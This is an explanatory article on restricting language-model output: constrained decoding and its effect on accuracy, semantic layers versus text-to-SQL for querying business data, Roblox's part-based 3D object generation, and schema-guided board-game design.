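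When an opening brace could also trigger the masking, the software sometimes cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning, and accuracy on maths dropped by over 30%. Triggering the masking only on the end-of-text token largely solved this. The masked answer added 5 to 20 tokens.

With this method, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on the school maths problems, compared with 66.2% when software searched the free text for a phrase such as "answer is". The reasoning was identical, so the whole gain came from recovering the answer more reliably. The paper's comparison with fully formatted output is less convincing for Llama 3, because its figures for "constrained" output match those Tam and colleagues had published for JSON requested in the prompt, without masking.

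Much of the same team made a better comparison in October, in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026). They masked either the whole output, including a JSON field for the reasoning, or only the answer at the end. On the letter puzzle, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% with everything masked and 71.0% with only the answer masked. Qwen3.5 27B, a newer and larger model, scored 93.3% and 95.7%, so reasoning inside JSON hurt it much less.

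Other experiments support the same order of work:

- Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step. Compared with formatting in one go, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and worsened 2.
- They also let the models think in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer, as many recent models do by default. This improved 43 combinations and worsened 11. It did not help with the LaTeX writing.
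- In *Capacity, Not Format*, adding the structure late recovered 80–87% of the accuracy that weaker models had lost.
- Ray found that four small models got 40.7% of answers right when they reasoned first, and 26.8% when they had to fill in an answer-only schema directly. This was a small trial, with 20 examples of each kind of task.

A separate reformatting step roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the second step can introduce mistakes of its own.

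### A proof that masking does no harm, and its assumptions

The October paper also contains a proof that, under certain conditions, masking can't make a model less accurate. Take the prompt and the reasoning as given, and consider only the final answer. Without masking, the probability that the model writes the correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each of these by the value of Z at that step, so

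q(correct answer) = p(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Each Z is a sum of probabilities and cannot be greater than 1, so the division cannot make the result smaller. It makes it larger whenever the mask blocks something the model might otherwise have written along the way. If the shop's customer did want to cancel, masking raises the probability of the right action from 0.3 to 0.6.

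The proof applies when the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same, and the format allows the correct answer. Masking the reasoning can change it, so the proof does not apply to that case. Lee and colleagues masked the reasoning along with the answer, so the loss they measured does not contradict the proof.

The two papers also scored answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it broke the format, even when a person could easily have read it. Gemma 2 9B therefore scored 0% on maths when JSON was requested but not enforced, and 86.7% with masking. That gain matters to a business whose software would reject the unmasked outputs, but it doesn't mean the model reasoned better. Lee and colleagues extracted answers from badly formatted outputs where they could, so correcting the format through masking could add little to their scores.

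The proof covers how often the output is correct, but not what happens when it is incorrect. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the correct output might be the only valid one that begins with B.

| Method | Correct | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 9% | 0.9% | 90.1% |
| Masking | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Discarding invalid outputs and trying again | 91% | 9% | 0% |

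Masking raises the share of correct outputs, as the proof requires, but only by one percentage point. It mainly turns detectable format errors into wrong answers that pass a format check. Ray measured a similar shift in three models with fewer than two billion parameters. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, and the share that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share with the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, but many of the lost right answers had been in a form that software could not use. The share that were both right and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

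Ray's calendar experiment is harder to reconcile with the proof. Without masking, the same model produced 200 entries, all valid and 183 of them correct. With masking, only 96 were correct. A mask that blocked only invalid text should have had nothing to block, so one of the assumptions must have failed. Perhaps the masking software was stricter than the validity check and required, for instance, a fixed order of fields. In 102 of the 104 wrong entries, the only mistake was the length of the meeting, which also suggests a specific fault rather than a general loss of ability. The experiment shows that masking can fail badly with a particular combination of model, schema and software, but it is weak evidence about masking in general.

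### When the format restricts the answer itself

Most of this dispute is about wrapping a freely chosen answer in JSON. A fixed list of rooms or actions also limits what the answer can be, which can help a lot when the list contains the right answer. Tam and colleagues gave models a patient's details and 49 possible diseases. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose correctly 41.6% of the time in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode. They suggested that JSON mode had narrowed the possible answers, though GPT-3.5 Turbo gained only about eight points.

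Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect on the letter puzzle. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely first, enforcing JSON alone left its score unchanged at 53.6%. Requiring the answer to have four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the rule made it write "oyaa". Other gains came from removing spaces between the letters, which a few lines of code could have done.

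The wording of the allowed outputs also matters. The same researchers asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" and then blocked both words, leaving ten substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5 4B's score fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, although the substitutes could express the same judgement. A company that uses internal names for actions may have the same problem if the prompt doesn't explain them.

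If the right answer isn't on the list, masking sets its probability to zero, and letting the model reason first doesn't change that. The shop's model can work out in plain English that the customer wants a parcel sent to a new address, but it still has to choose between a refund and a cancellation.

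## Answering business questions through a fixed list of metrics

Many companies let their staff question a database in plain language, which they can do in two ways. In text-to-SQL, a language model writes the query in SQL, the standard database language. With a semantic layer, the model picks from metrics that people have defined in advance, and software builds the query. Several companies have compared the two, so this is one of the better-measured examples of restricting a model to a fixed list. However, most of those companies sell a product that the results favour.

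### One question by two routes

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks for the total loss on each claim. Total loss is the payments the company has made plus its reserves, the money it has set aside for payments it still expects to make. The database stores these amounts in one table, marks them as payments or reserves in others, and stores the claim numbers in yet another.

A model writing SQL reads the definitions of the tables. It has to work out what "total loss" means and how to join the tables, that is, match up their rows. Say one claim has payments of $1,000 and $500 and reserves of $2,000 and $3,000, so the right answer is $6,500. If the query joins the payments and the reserves to the claim in a single step, the database pairs every payment with every reserve:

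| Payment | Reserve |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | $3,000 |
| $500 | $2,000 |
| $500 | $3,000 |
| **Sum: $3,000** | **Sum: $10,000** |

The query reports a loss of $13,000, twice the true figure. The SQL is valid, so the database gives no error.

A semantic layer is a fixed ontology for a database. People list the entities it covers, such as claims and policies, and how they relate. They also define metrics, which are quantities with a set formula, and dimensions, the properties by which users can group or filter a metric. SLayer, a tool that imports such definitions, uses this very question as an example in its documentation. The metric "total_loss_amount" is the sum of two others, "loss_payment_amount" and "loss_reserve_amount", each with a filter for the right kind of amount. A language model would only have to choose:

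metric: total_loss_amount
group by: claim number

The software writes the SQL, including the joins. It adds up the payments and the reserves separately and gets $6,500. But if the employee then asks for the largest single payment on each claim and nobody has defined that metric, the model can't request it, even though every payment is in the database.

### dbt's eleven questions

The best-known comparison uses questions about an invented insurer called ACME. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023) introduced the questions and reported that GPT-4 answered 16% correctly by writing SQL and 54% correctly by querying a knowledge graph, which describes the same data as entities and named relationships. dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, then tried eleven of the questions on its own product. Ganz and Perigaud repeated that test for the company with newer models in *Semantic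 Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (2026). Each model answered every question 20 times by each method, so each percentage across all eleven questions is based on 220 answers.

| Method and model | Eight questions the layer could express | Three it could not | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL, GPT-4 (2023) | 26.9% | 48.3% | 32.7% |
| Text-to-SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 62.5% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
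| Text-to-SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex (2026) | 51.2% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Semantic layer, GPT-4 (2023) | 83.1% | 0% | 60.5% |
| Semantic layer, both 2026 models | 100% | 0% | 72.7% |

The semantic layer scored zero on three questions because they needed a longer chain of joins than dbt's query builder, MetricFlow, allows, so a better model made no difference. GPT-5.3 Codex answered those three correctly every time when it could write its own SQL. Over all eleven questions, the layer's lead over model-written SQL fell from 28 points in 2023 to 8 in 2026. On the eight questions the layer could express, its lead was still 37.5 points with one model and 49 with the other.

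The choice of questions favoured the semantic layer. *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs*, dbt Labs' 2023 account of the test, explains that the company used only questions that called for totals or averages and did not need too many joins, since these were closest to what people would ask a semantic layer. The company also added plain-English descriptions of the data, and found that one of them raised accuracy on several questions from 0% to 100%. Text-to-SQL had an advantage too, because Ganz and Perigaud put the definitions of the entire database into the model's prompt, which they say would be impractical for a larger database.

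Extra reasoning helped some models write SQL but not others. In a preliminary test on the eight questions, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex both scored 50% with no reasoning and 65% at the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.5% at every level of effort. That is five of the eight questions, so the Claude models probably missed the same three each time. Repeating the same errors would suggest that they lacked some fact about the data, which longer reasoning would not supply.

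### A language model extends the list

Ganz and Perigaud then asked a language model to make all eleven questions answerable with as few additions as possible. It wrote all the code for three new data models (dbt's term for tables built from existing ones) and the definitions that the layer needed. The new tables joined some of the existing ones in advance, which shortened the chains.

| Method | Model | Original tables | With three data models |
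|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic layer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Semantic layer | GPT-5.3 Codex | 72.7% | 100% |
| Text-to-SQL | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 90.0% |
| Text-to-SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.5% | 84.1% |

Text-to-SQL gained about 25 and 20 points because a model writing SQL could also use the new tables. Better-organised data helped both methods, and the gap between them stayed at 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

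The language model knew which eleven questions it had to serve, so its success with them is little evidence that a model could extend the list to cover new questions. In a more ambitious attempt, Anthropic (2026) had a model write metric definitions from raw tables and records of past queries for the data agent that its own staff use. The definitions looked plausible but preserved the ambiguities they were meant to remove, and the agent did worse with them than with a smaller set that people had curated.

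The difference may be due to the models' tasks. dbt's model had to connect tables, and the researchers could check the result against known answers. Anthropic's model had to define terms such as "active user", including whether to count fraudulent accounts and what period to cover. Those choices depend on what the company wants to measure, so the data can't settle them. Anthropic now recommends that a model draft the documentation and a person take responsibility for each definition. A wrong definition can do more damage than a wrong query because everyone who uses the metric gets the same wrong number, and the agreement makes it look reliable.

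### Can the layer return a wrong number?

Ganz and Perigaud write that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data". When it can't answer, the user sees an error message, whereas text-to-SQL may return a plausible but wrong figure. However, their score of 98.2% means that four of 220 results were incorrect. They don't explain those four, which would contradict the claim if any were wrong figures rather than error messages.

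Claude Opus 4.6 had a larger unexplained loss in the preliminary test. It scored about 87% through the layer, on questions that the layer could express and that most of the other models got right every time. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* reports five runs per question for this test, so a model that failed one question every time would score 35 out of 40, or 87.5%.

Elsewhere in the article, the guarantee of a correct query depends on the model picking the right metric and dimensions, which the software cannot ensure. In the insurance example, a model that picks "loss_payment_amount" instead of "total_loss_amount" will wrongly report $1,500 instead of $6,500, even though the request is valid and the calculation follows the metric's definition exactly.

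Mistakes of this kind can be rare. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* reports a test on 38 of the ACME questions with three runs each. A model that could choose only from approved options gave 113 correct results, one refusal and no wrong numbers. The same model writing SQL directly gave 78 correct results and 29 wrong ones. In the other seven runs, the result matched the right answer, but a judging model classed the query as faulty and the match as a product of the particular data. The restricted system's lack of wrong numbers is a best case, because its developer had improved it while looking at these questions and excluded six others after seeing both systems' outputs.

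A result from Omni, another company that sells a semantic layer, is more direct evidence against "never". Omni tested its agent, which can query the data only through the layer, on 100 questions from its own staff, and it got 95 right. Omni also reports that the agent returned an answer every time, so the five failures were wrong answers rather than error messages.

The comparison with text-to-SQL still favours the layer. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) tested 28 models on 201 questions from staff at ClickHouse, a database company. The models could explore the database and run as many queries as they needed. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, got 76.6% right. The most common cause of failure was a wrong plan, which accounted for 53–82% of failures in every model that failed often enough to judge. Hardly any failures came from SQL that would not run. The scores are approximate because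 ClickHouse had no verified answers and accepted whatever at least two of three chosen models agreed on. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to set these answers and were also tested.

Both methods are probably harder to apply in a large company. The ACME database is small enough for a model to read in full, and its list of metrics is short. Anthropic describes data with hundreds of plausible candidates for one concept, and says the most common failure is choosing the wrong one. A longer list of metrics covers more questions but also contains more near-synonyms that a model could confuse.

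### Explaining the data and restricting the query

A semantic layer gives the model information, such as what "total loss" means, and stops the model from writing its own query. dbt's test changes both at once, so it can't show which one raised the scores.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested the effect of giving models business information without requiring them to use it. Three models wrote SQL to answer 99 questions about a retailer, once with only the table definitions and once with an additional document of about 2,200 tokens written by an analyst. The document explained, for instance, that "sales" means online sales unless otherwise specified, and that the data end in 2009, so "last quarter" refers to that year.

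| Model | Table definitions only | With the document | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 23.2 |

One table recorded how much of each product was in stock on each day. Without the document, the models often added up the daily figures and reported about a thousand times the actual stock. A sentence explaining the table fixed nearly all of these errors without restricting what the models could write.

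About 30% of the answers were still wrong, many of them to questions involving percentiles, correlations or other calculations that the document did not define. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, which sells an enforced semantic layer, call their gains a lower bound on what enforcement could provide. That doesn't follow, because an enforced layer can't calculate a percentile that nobody has defined. It refuses the question instead, which is safer than giving a wrong answer but no more accurate. It also refuses questions that a model would have answered correctly without a definition, as GPT-5.3 Codex did with the three from dbt.

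*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much a ready-made calculation adds to an explanation. Its test questions were about card-payment fees, and were difficult because they depended on rules that the tables don't state. For example, an empty field in a fee rule means that the fee applies to every value, and a model that reads it as "unknown" gets a plausible but wrong number. Ye tested four models with documentation that they could look up one rule at a time, and with a copy that had the same structure but no explanations. The explanations raised accuracy on hard questions by 26 to 36 points.

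Ye also turned the documented rules into database views, which are stored queries that work like tables. The views correctly answered all 176 hard questions they covered. On the same questions, models that wrote their own SQL from the documentation fell short by 39, 37, 26 and 5 points, from the weakest model to the strongest. This is good evidence that better models reduce the need for predefined calculations, at least where someone has written the rules down. The views did not help with the other 156 hard questions. Where these questions required further calculations based on the fee rules, the models' shortfall stayed between 40 and 54 points, and stronger models did not clearly do better.

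Omni found a larger benefit from enforcement. It gave a coding agent its semantic model and a guide to using it, but let the agent write SQL. That agent scored 21 points lower than Omni's own agent. It once read a warning that joining sales campaigns through their members would inflate the totals, then wrote that join anyway and credited a campaign with $55.5 billion in potential sales. The 21-point gap is hard to interpret, because Omni's agent also had a second agent checking its answers, and the gap was only about eight points before Omni improved the definitions. Still, the campaign error shows that a model can fail to use correct information it has been given.

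The purpose of enforcement is clearer when the rule governs who may see the data. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, simulated a car-dealer business in which a regional manager could see only the dealers in one region. A model given exact metric definitions broke access rules like this on 35–47% of questions. When software supplied the rules, checked each query against them and sent violations back for correction, the figure was zero for all four models tested. The experiment exaggerates the contrast because the first model was not told the access rules, but it could have ignored them even if they had been in its prompt. The software was less reliable at getting models to refuse requests for undefined metrics, which even the strongest model sometimes failed to do.

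### Fixed relationships and open calculations

In September 2026, the software company Bodo took an intermediate approach in which a language model writes queries in PyDough, Bodo's own query language, and a compiler translates them into SQL. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on dbt's questions, using the original tables without the three added data models.

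Before anyone asks a question, Bodo's software builds a map of the tables, their columns and the relationships between them. It also collects statistics on each column, which a language model turns into a short description. The compiler rejects any query that refers to something missing from the map. Within the map, the model can filter, group and calculate freely, so it could query the largest payment on each claim without a metric for it. The description languages of the 1980s offered similar freedom within their fixed constructs.

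It is hard to tell how much of the perfect score comes from the language, because the system also compares candidate answers, which might have improved plain SQL as well. For each question, it writes five drafts to find the relevant columns, then writes three candidate answers, runs them and compares the results. If the results differ, another call to the model picks one. The process takes about eleven calls and costs 1.5 cents per question.

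Muller-Molina also argues that the model can't get a join wrong because it never writes one. However, the model still chooses which relationships to follow, and it can choose a valid one that doesn't match the question. In the ACME database, the same table links people to policies as holders, selling agents and underwriters. If asked for the premiums of each policy holder, the model could follow the link to the agent instead, and the query would still compile.

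Bodo has an interest in the result, and its article gives dbt's best score as 98.2%, omitting the 100% that GPT-5.3 Codex reached. Bodo also ran the queries on different database software, because dbt's test requires an account on dbt's platform. The questions have been public since 2023. Two systems have scored 100% on them, so they can no longer show which method is better.

### Using both methods

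dbt Labs itself recommends a combination: the semantic layer for figures that have to be right, such as those for a company's board, and SQL for exploring questions that the layer doesn't cover. Anthropic's agent follows roughly this plan. Its instructions require it to try the semantic layer first, and it may write SQL only if no metric fits. A note under each answer shows which route it took, so a reader knows when to check more carefully. Anthropic says it still has no robust solution for wrong answers that look plausible and go unchallenged.

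The definitions and guidance also need constant upkeep. Anthropic saw its agent's accuracy on test questions fall from about 95% to 65% in a month as the written guidance fell behind changes in the data. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) traces some of its agent's failures to joins and columns that were in the database but that nobody had added to the semantic layer. A better agent would not have fixed these failures, which required changes to the layer.

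A company can find such gaps by watching what people ask. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's agent that works in the company's chat system and can read only approved tables. When a question needs other data, the agent says so. Peng and Zhao track the share of queries that go through the approved definitions in each part of the business, and call it the most useful number they collect. When it drops, either the guidance is out of date or people have started asking questions that the semantic layer doesn't cover.

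## Generating game objects on Roblox, from two templates to open part lists

A company can add a missing metric to its semantic layer when somebody asks for it. Roblox, an online platform where people build games and play each other's, had a harder problem because a player may ask for any object. In February 2026 it released a system that turned a typed request into a working object, but only if the object fitted one of two templates. By June, developers could write their own templates, but they still had to supply the scripts that made the objects do anything. Roblox had therefore loosened the restriction on object types but kept the restriction to predefined behaviours.

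### From "green dragon car" to a car that drives

Roblox had already trained a model called Cube to make 3D objects from text. Each object was a single mesh, a surface built from small triangles. A car might look right, but its wheels were part of the same piece as its roof and couldn't turn separately. In February, Roblox added schemas that specify an object's parts, and called the result "4D generation", with interactivity as the fourth dimension. The Car-5 schema divides a car into a body and four separate wheels. The only other schema, Body-1, produces any object as a single piece.

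Roblox's *Model generation*, a guide for developers, uses the prompt "green dragon car with 4 wheels". The request goes through five steps:

1. The game's code sends Cube the prompt and the name of the schema, Car-5.
2. Cube generates five meshes and labels them with the five names.
3. The code measures the car and rescales it so that its longest side is 16 units. A car 8 units long, 4 wide and 3 high would double in size.
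4. The code looks up each part by name and passes all five to a driving script that Roblox wrote in advance. Two settings put the driver inside the car and keep the driver visible.
5. The script adapts to the car's size and shape, and adds a brake, a nitro boost, sound and visual effects, and a speedometer.

The last step matters because every generated car is different. A wheel of radius r on a car moving at speed v should turn at v / r radians per second. If a script assumed a radius of 1 but the dragon car's wheels had a radius of 2, they would spin twice as fast as they should.

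A player invents the car after the script is written, so the scriptwriter can rely only on the names of its parts. The code searches for a part called "front left wheel", and if Cube had labelled it "left tyre", the search would find nothing. Software can detect a missing part, and Roblox's *GenerationService*, the technical reference for the feature, lists schema mismatches among the problems that produce an error. But checking names can't establish that the mesh called "front left wheel" is at the front left. A car with its front and rear labels swapped would be a valid output, but it would steer with its back wheels.

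### Requests that fit neither template

Body-1 isn't limited to static objects, because a script can move a one-piece object as a whole. In Wish Master, a game where players wish for objects and see them appear, people made planes and dragons that flew. These were probably single pieces, since only two schemas were available. The propeller on a one-piece plane can't spin, because it can't move separately from the rest of the plane.

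Neither template could provide a bicycle with turning wheels, a lorry with six wheels or a cupboard that opens. Roblox's *[Beta] 4D Generation* (2026), the announcement to developers, promised custom schemas later in the year, such as one for an oven with a door, a handle, knobs and burners. In the meantime, Roblox let developers vary the behaviour of existing objects by using a language model to turn a player's words into JSON settings for a script. A "rocket car" might get a higher top speed, but only if the script had a setting for it.

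Wish Master's developer, Laksh, told Roblox that players asked for things that didn't exist or worded their wishes in ways his team hadn't expected. The team kept changing how the game interpreted wishes. The heating assistant had the same difficulty with free-form requests, but Wish Master's players could ask for a much larger range of things.

### How much people used it

Nearly 200 developers signed up for early access, which began in November 2025, and a few dozen started adding the feature to their games. Players generated more than 160,000 objects. That is good evidence that people wanted to try it, but the count includes every object, whether or not it was what the player had in mind, so it is little help in judging coverage.

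Laksh also reported that players who used 4D generation in Wish Master had an average 64% increase in play time. Roblox quoted the figure in its launch announcement without saying what the increase was measured against. If the comparison was with players who didn't use the feature, the figure doesn't show that the feature kept anyone playing, because keen players stay longer and are also more likely to try whatever a game offers.

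Suppose a game has 100 casual players, who stay for 10 minutes, and 100 keen players, who stay for 30. A quarter of the casual players and three quarters of the keen ones try the feature, and it changes nobody's play time. The users then average (25 × 10 + 75 × 30) / 100 = 25 minutes, which is 67% more than the others' average of 15. Waiting could widen the gap a little, since each object took 20 to 40 seconds to generate. To measure the feature's effect, Laksh would have to switch it on for a random half of the players and compare the halves.

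### CubePart and open part lists

In May 2026, Roblox researchers presented a model that accepts any list of part names. In *CubePart*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed list could serve every game, because games need to divide the same object differently. One game needs car doors that open, while another needs a bonnet that lifts to expose the engine. Roblox's own account of the research, also titled *CubePart*, describes the list as a contract between the object and the game's code. The developer writes the list, and the model has to produce an object that fits it.

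One of Roblox's examples is a cartoonish tow truck with the parts "cab", "chassis", "wheels", "roof beacon" and "tow assembly". The model works in two stages:

- Stage one produces the whole truck as a single shape. The researchers trained it on about 4.7 million pairs of shapes and descriptions, most of them synthetic. At first it sometimes left out a part that the prompt had named, such as a steering wheel, or made an exhaust pipe far too prominent. Further training on prompts that listed the parts largely corrected this.
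- Stage two takes the finished shape and generates a separate mesh for each name. For the cab, it receives the full list of parts and an instruction to produce the cab. Extra layers in the network exchange information between the parts while the model generates them, so that the cab ends where the chassis begins.

Splitting the work this way makes sense because shapes with labelled parts are much scarcer than shapes with a description. Stage one learns what a tow truck looks like from the larger collection of described shapes, and stage two only has to learn where to divide it into parts. The two stages together take five to seven seconds on a powerful data-centre chip.

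Stage two still needed more labelled parts than anyone had published. Zhu and colleagues collected about 462,000 objects with 2.02 million parts, over 11 times as many objects as the largest earlier collection they compare it with. Artists had built these objects from separate pieces, but often used too many and named them inconsistently. The researchers' software rendered each object from 14 angles and numbered every piece. GPT-5 then grouped the pieces and named the groups, for example combining a car's rim, tyre and hub into one "front left wheel".

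### How well CubePart divides an object

The researchers tested stage two on a collection of 200 objects that people had divided and labelled by hand. For each part, they calculated an F-score, which is normally

F = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of points on the generated surface that lie close to the true surface, and R is the share of points on the true surface that lie close to the generated one. A perfect part scores 1. "Close" meant within 0.1, in a box 2 units wide that held the whole object.

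The researchers compared CubePart with four existing methods: PartCrafter, PartPacker, HoloPart and OmniPart. HoloPart and OmniPart needed other models to mark out the parts.

| Method | What it received | F-score for parts | F-score for whole object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartCrafter | An image | 0.290 | 0.552 |
| PartPacker | An image | 0.475 | 0.792 |
| HoloPart | The true shape, divided by another model using the part names | 0.549 | 0.970 |
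| OmniPart | An image with marked regions, and the true shape as small cubes | 0.630 | 0.970 |
| CubePart | The true shape and the part names | 0.743 | 0.974 |

HoloPart is the fairest comparison because it started from the same shape and the same names, and CubePart's lead of about 0.19 over it is substantial. The scores for whole objects mean less, because the three methods that received the true shape all scored about 0.97, and the two that had to infer it from an image scored lower. The matching of parts favoured the three rivals that return parts without names, because the researchers matched each true part with whichever output fitted best, while CubePart had to produce the right part under the right name.

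Removing the extra layers that connect the parts made the largest difference, lowering the score for parts from 0.743 to 0.398. CubePart started from a correct shape, so the test did not cover the whole route from a prompt to a working object. The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous for small parts. A door handle with the wrong shape might still score well if it was in the right place.

Zhu and colleagues describe several remaining faults. The model sometimes swaps left and right, or puts a part at the wrong end. They attribute this to GPT-5's labels, which occasionally confused the object's own left with the left of the picture. For example, when a car faces the camera, its left wheels are on the right of the image. Neighbouring parts can also overlap where they touch, which might make a door catch on its frame. All the parts are rigid, so the model can divide a robot's arm at the elbow but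 can't make an animal's skin stretch.

The paper says that the method guarantees a match with the developer's list, but it also reports that the model occasionally drops a part when the shape is complicated, so it would be more accurate to say that the output usually matches. The parts that a name covers can also depend on what else is on the list. When the researchers asked for a vehicle in two parts, the fenders came out as part of the wheels, so a script that turned the wheels would have turned the fenders too. Adding "fenders" to the list separated them.

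### Open parts, prewritten behaviours

Listing a part makes a behaviour possible but doesn't produce it. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this with a car that looks like a jellyfish. Five parts were enough for it to drive. To add lights and exhaust effects, they had to list the headlights and the exhaust pipe as separate parts. To make it shoot, they listed a gun and also provided scripts that created the bullets and the visual effects. Without those scripts, the gun would have done nothing, much as the heating assistant could record an open window but couldn't act on it.

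Opening the list also gave developers more to do. When every car followed Car-5, one driving script worked for all of them. By 11 June 2026, Roblox's public service accepted custom lists as well as the two original schemas. Its reference page gives the example of a wooden cart with wheels called "wheel_fl", "wheel_fr", "wheel_rl" and "wheel_rr". The dragon car's code would not find these wheels, because it looks for "front left wheel". Changing four names is easy, but a cart with three wheels needs a different script, so Roblox can no longer write and test one behaviour that fits everyone's objects.

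Players don't necessarily get more freedom either, because the developer decides which parts an object needs before the player types anything. If the developer's list has no door, a player who asks for an oven with a working door still gets one whose door won't open.

### Generating the game as well

A few weeks later, Roblox began to move beyond predefined behaviours. Its tool Build, which Roblox (2026) released for public testing in New Zealand on 28 July, turns a prompt into a basic game. The company's example is a cosy adventure in a dense forest with obstacles. AI models produce the gameplay mechanics as well as the scenery, characters and sound, so the user doesn't need to script each behaviour. Build goes further than the language model that extended dbt's list of metrics, because that model added definitions to a query builder that people had written.

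With Build, more of the checking happens after generation. The creator plays the game and asks for changes, and Roblox runs safety checks before publication. Its ranking system then favours games that players return to. Roblox also announced an agent that will look for bugs by playing. None of these steps gives the advance assurance that Car-5 gave a driving script. That may be acceptable for a game, because a creator who finds a broken door can easily ask for another.

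*Roblox presume de 70.000 juegos creados con IA en cinco meses* (Sanz, 2026) reported at the end of October that people had made 70,000 games with Build. According to PlayGround.ru's *Roblox хвастается "взрывом контента" благодаря ИИ*, more than 500,000 people had tried the tool, about seven for every published game. Both figures come from Roblox, and neither measures how many of the games work well or have any players.

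The most popular games provide better evidence of quality. Drawing on the company's results, Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*, reports that developers had used AI to speed up work on over four fifths of the 100 Roblox games with the most hours of play in October. "Used AI" could mean anything from writing most of the code to drawing one image, but Takahashi also reports that a game made almost entirely with AI had reached the top ten by number of simultaneous players. Its makers evidently didn't need a person to write most of its behaviours by hand, whatever tools they used. In November, Roblox added a test version of a tool that builds whole locations from a description or a picture, according to Igromania's *Создавать игры в Roblox станет проще с ИИ-инструментами* (2026).

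Dream Racers, a kart-racing game that the studio Studsy released on 1 September, instead restricts what players can ask for. Cube generates each player's vehicle. According to GamesBeat's *How Dream Racers uses Roblox’s Cube AI to generate playable vehicles*, players choose three words from a "word shop" that the studio has put together, rather than typing freely, and get something like a "Skeleton Parrot Mule Kart". The words affect how the kart handles as well as how it looks.

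A fixed vocabulary still allows a lot of variety. If the shop had 100 words, players could choose 161,700 different sets of three. The studio could decide in advance how each word affects a kart's speed or grip, which would be impossible if players could type anything. Studsy's founder, Kaya-kii Ndlovu, also talked about making fire-themed and ice-themed karts clash, which would require the game to identify each kart's theme. Laksh's team had to keep working out what players meant. Studsy avoids this because its players can only use words the studio has already interpreted. Better models might make players' meaning easier to work out, but a racing game would still need rules that are fair to everyone.

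### Testing a fixed list on board games

The Roblox examples don't show whether a fixed list makes a game's design better or worse. *Generative Ontology* (Cheung, 2026) tested this with board games. Its schema required every design to have a goal, an end condition, a set of components and a few mechanisms from a fixed list, such as "deck building" and "area control". Other rules connected these entries, so a deck-building game, for example, had to include cards.

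Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, produced 120 game designs, three for each of ten themes under each of four conditions. In the full pipeline, separate calls to the model handled the mechanics, the theme, the components and a search for weaknesses that players could exploit. The pipeline also retrieved similar published games as examples.

| Condition | Consistency errors per design | Required fields completed |
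|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 5.03 | 100% |
| Schema only | 0.10 | 100% |
| Schema and rules, one designer | 0.00 | 83% |
| Full pipeline | 0.00 | 100% |

The schema alone removed 98% of the errors. The same model also judged each design for fun and for qualities such as strategic depth and elegance, but neither the schema nor the added rules improved these scores. The full pipeline scored higher than the single designer with the same rules, by 1.12 standard deviations for fun and 1.59 for strategic depth. Cheung credits the specialised roles, but the pipeline also added the retrieved examples and a round of revision, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

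The improvement over free writing was much smaller. Cheung's figures for cost per point of fun imply average scores of roughly 7.8 for free writing and 8.1 for the full pipeline, which used about eight and a half times as many tokens. He concludes that constraints enable creativity, but his results fit a more modest reading, in which constraints made the designs consistent and the extra work made up for the richness they removed.

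The judge is the weakest part of the study. Cheung had it score ten designs five times each, and seven of its nine measures were reasonably stable. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and this one was the same model that produced the designs. Nobody played any of the games. The judge gave 20 published games an average of 8.90 for fun and the pipeline's designs 8.07. That gap may be real, but the published games included *Catan* and *Ticket to Ride*, which were probably described in the model's training data, and this may have raised their scores. The judge also didn't score originality, the quality most likely to suffer when a list prevents the model from inventing a new mechanism.

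### Whose idea of an object

Cheung's error checker found an average of 2.80 consistency errors in each published game and only 1.27 in each generated design. (The first experiment had reported no errors in those same designs, so the two counts are hard to reconcile.) Cheung explains that the published games had special tokens, standing figures and custom boards that fell outside the checker's categories. The checker therefore reported errors in successful games because its list of categories was incomplete. Some of the 5.03 errors in the freely written designs may have had the same cause.

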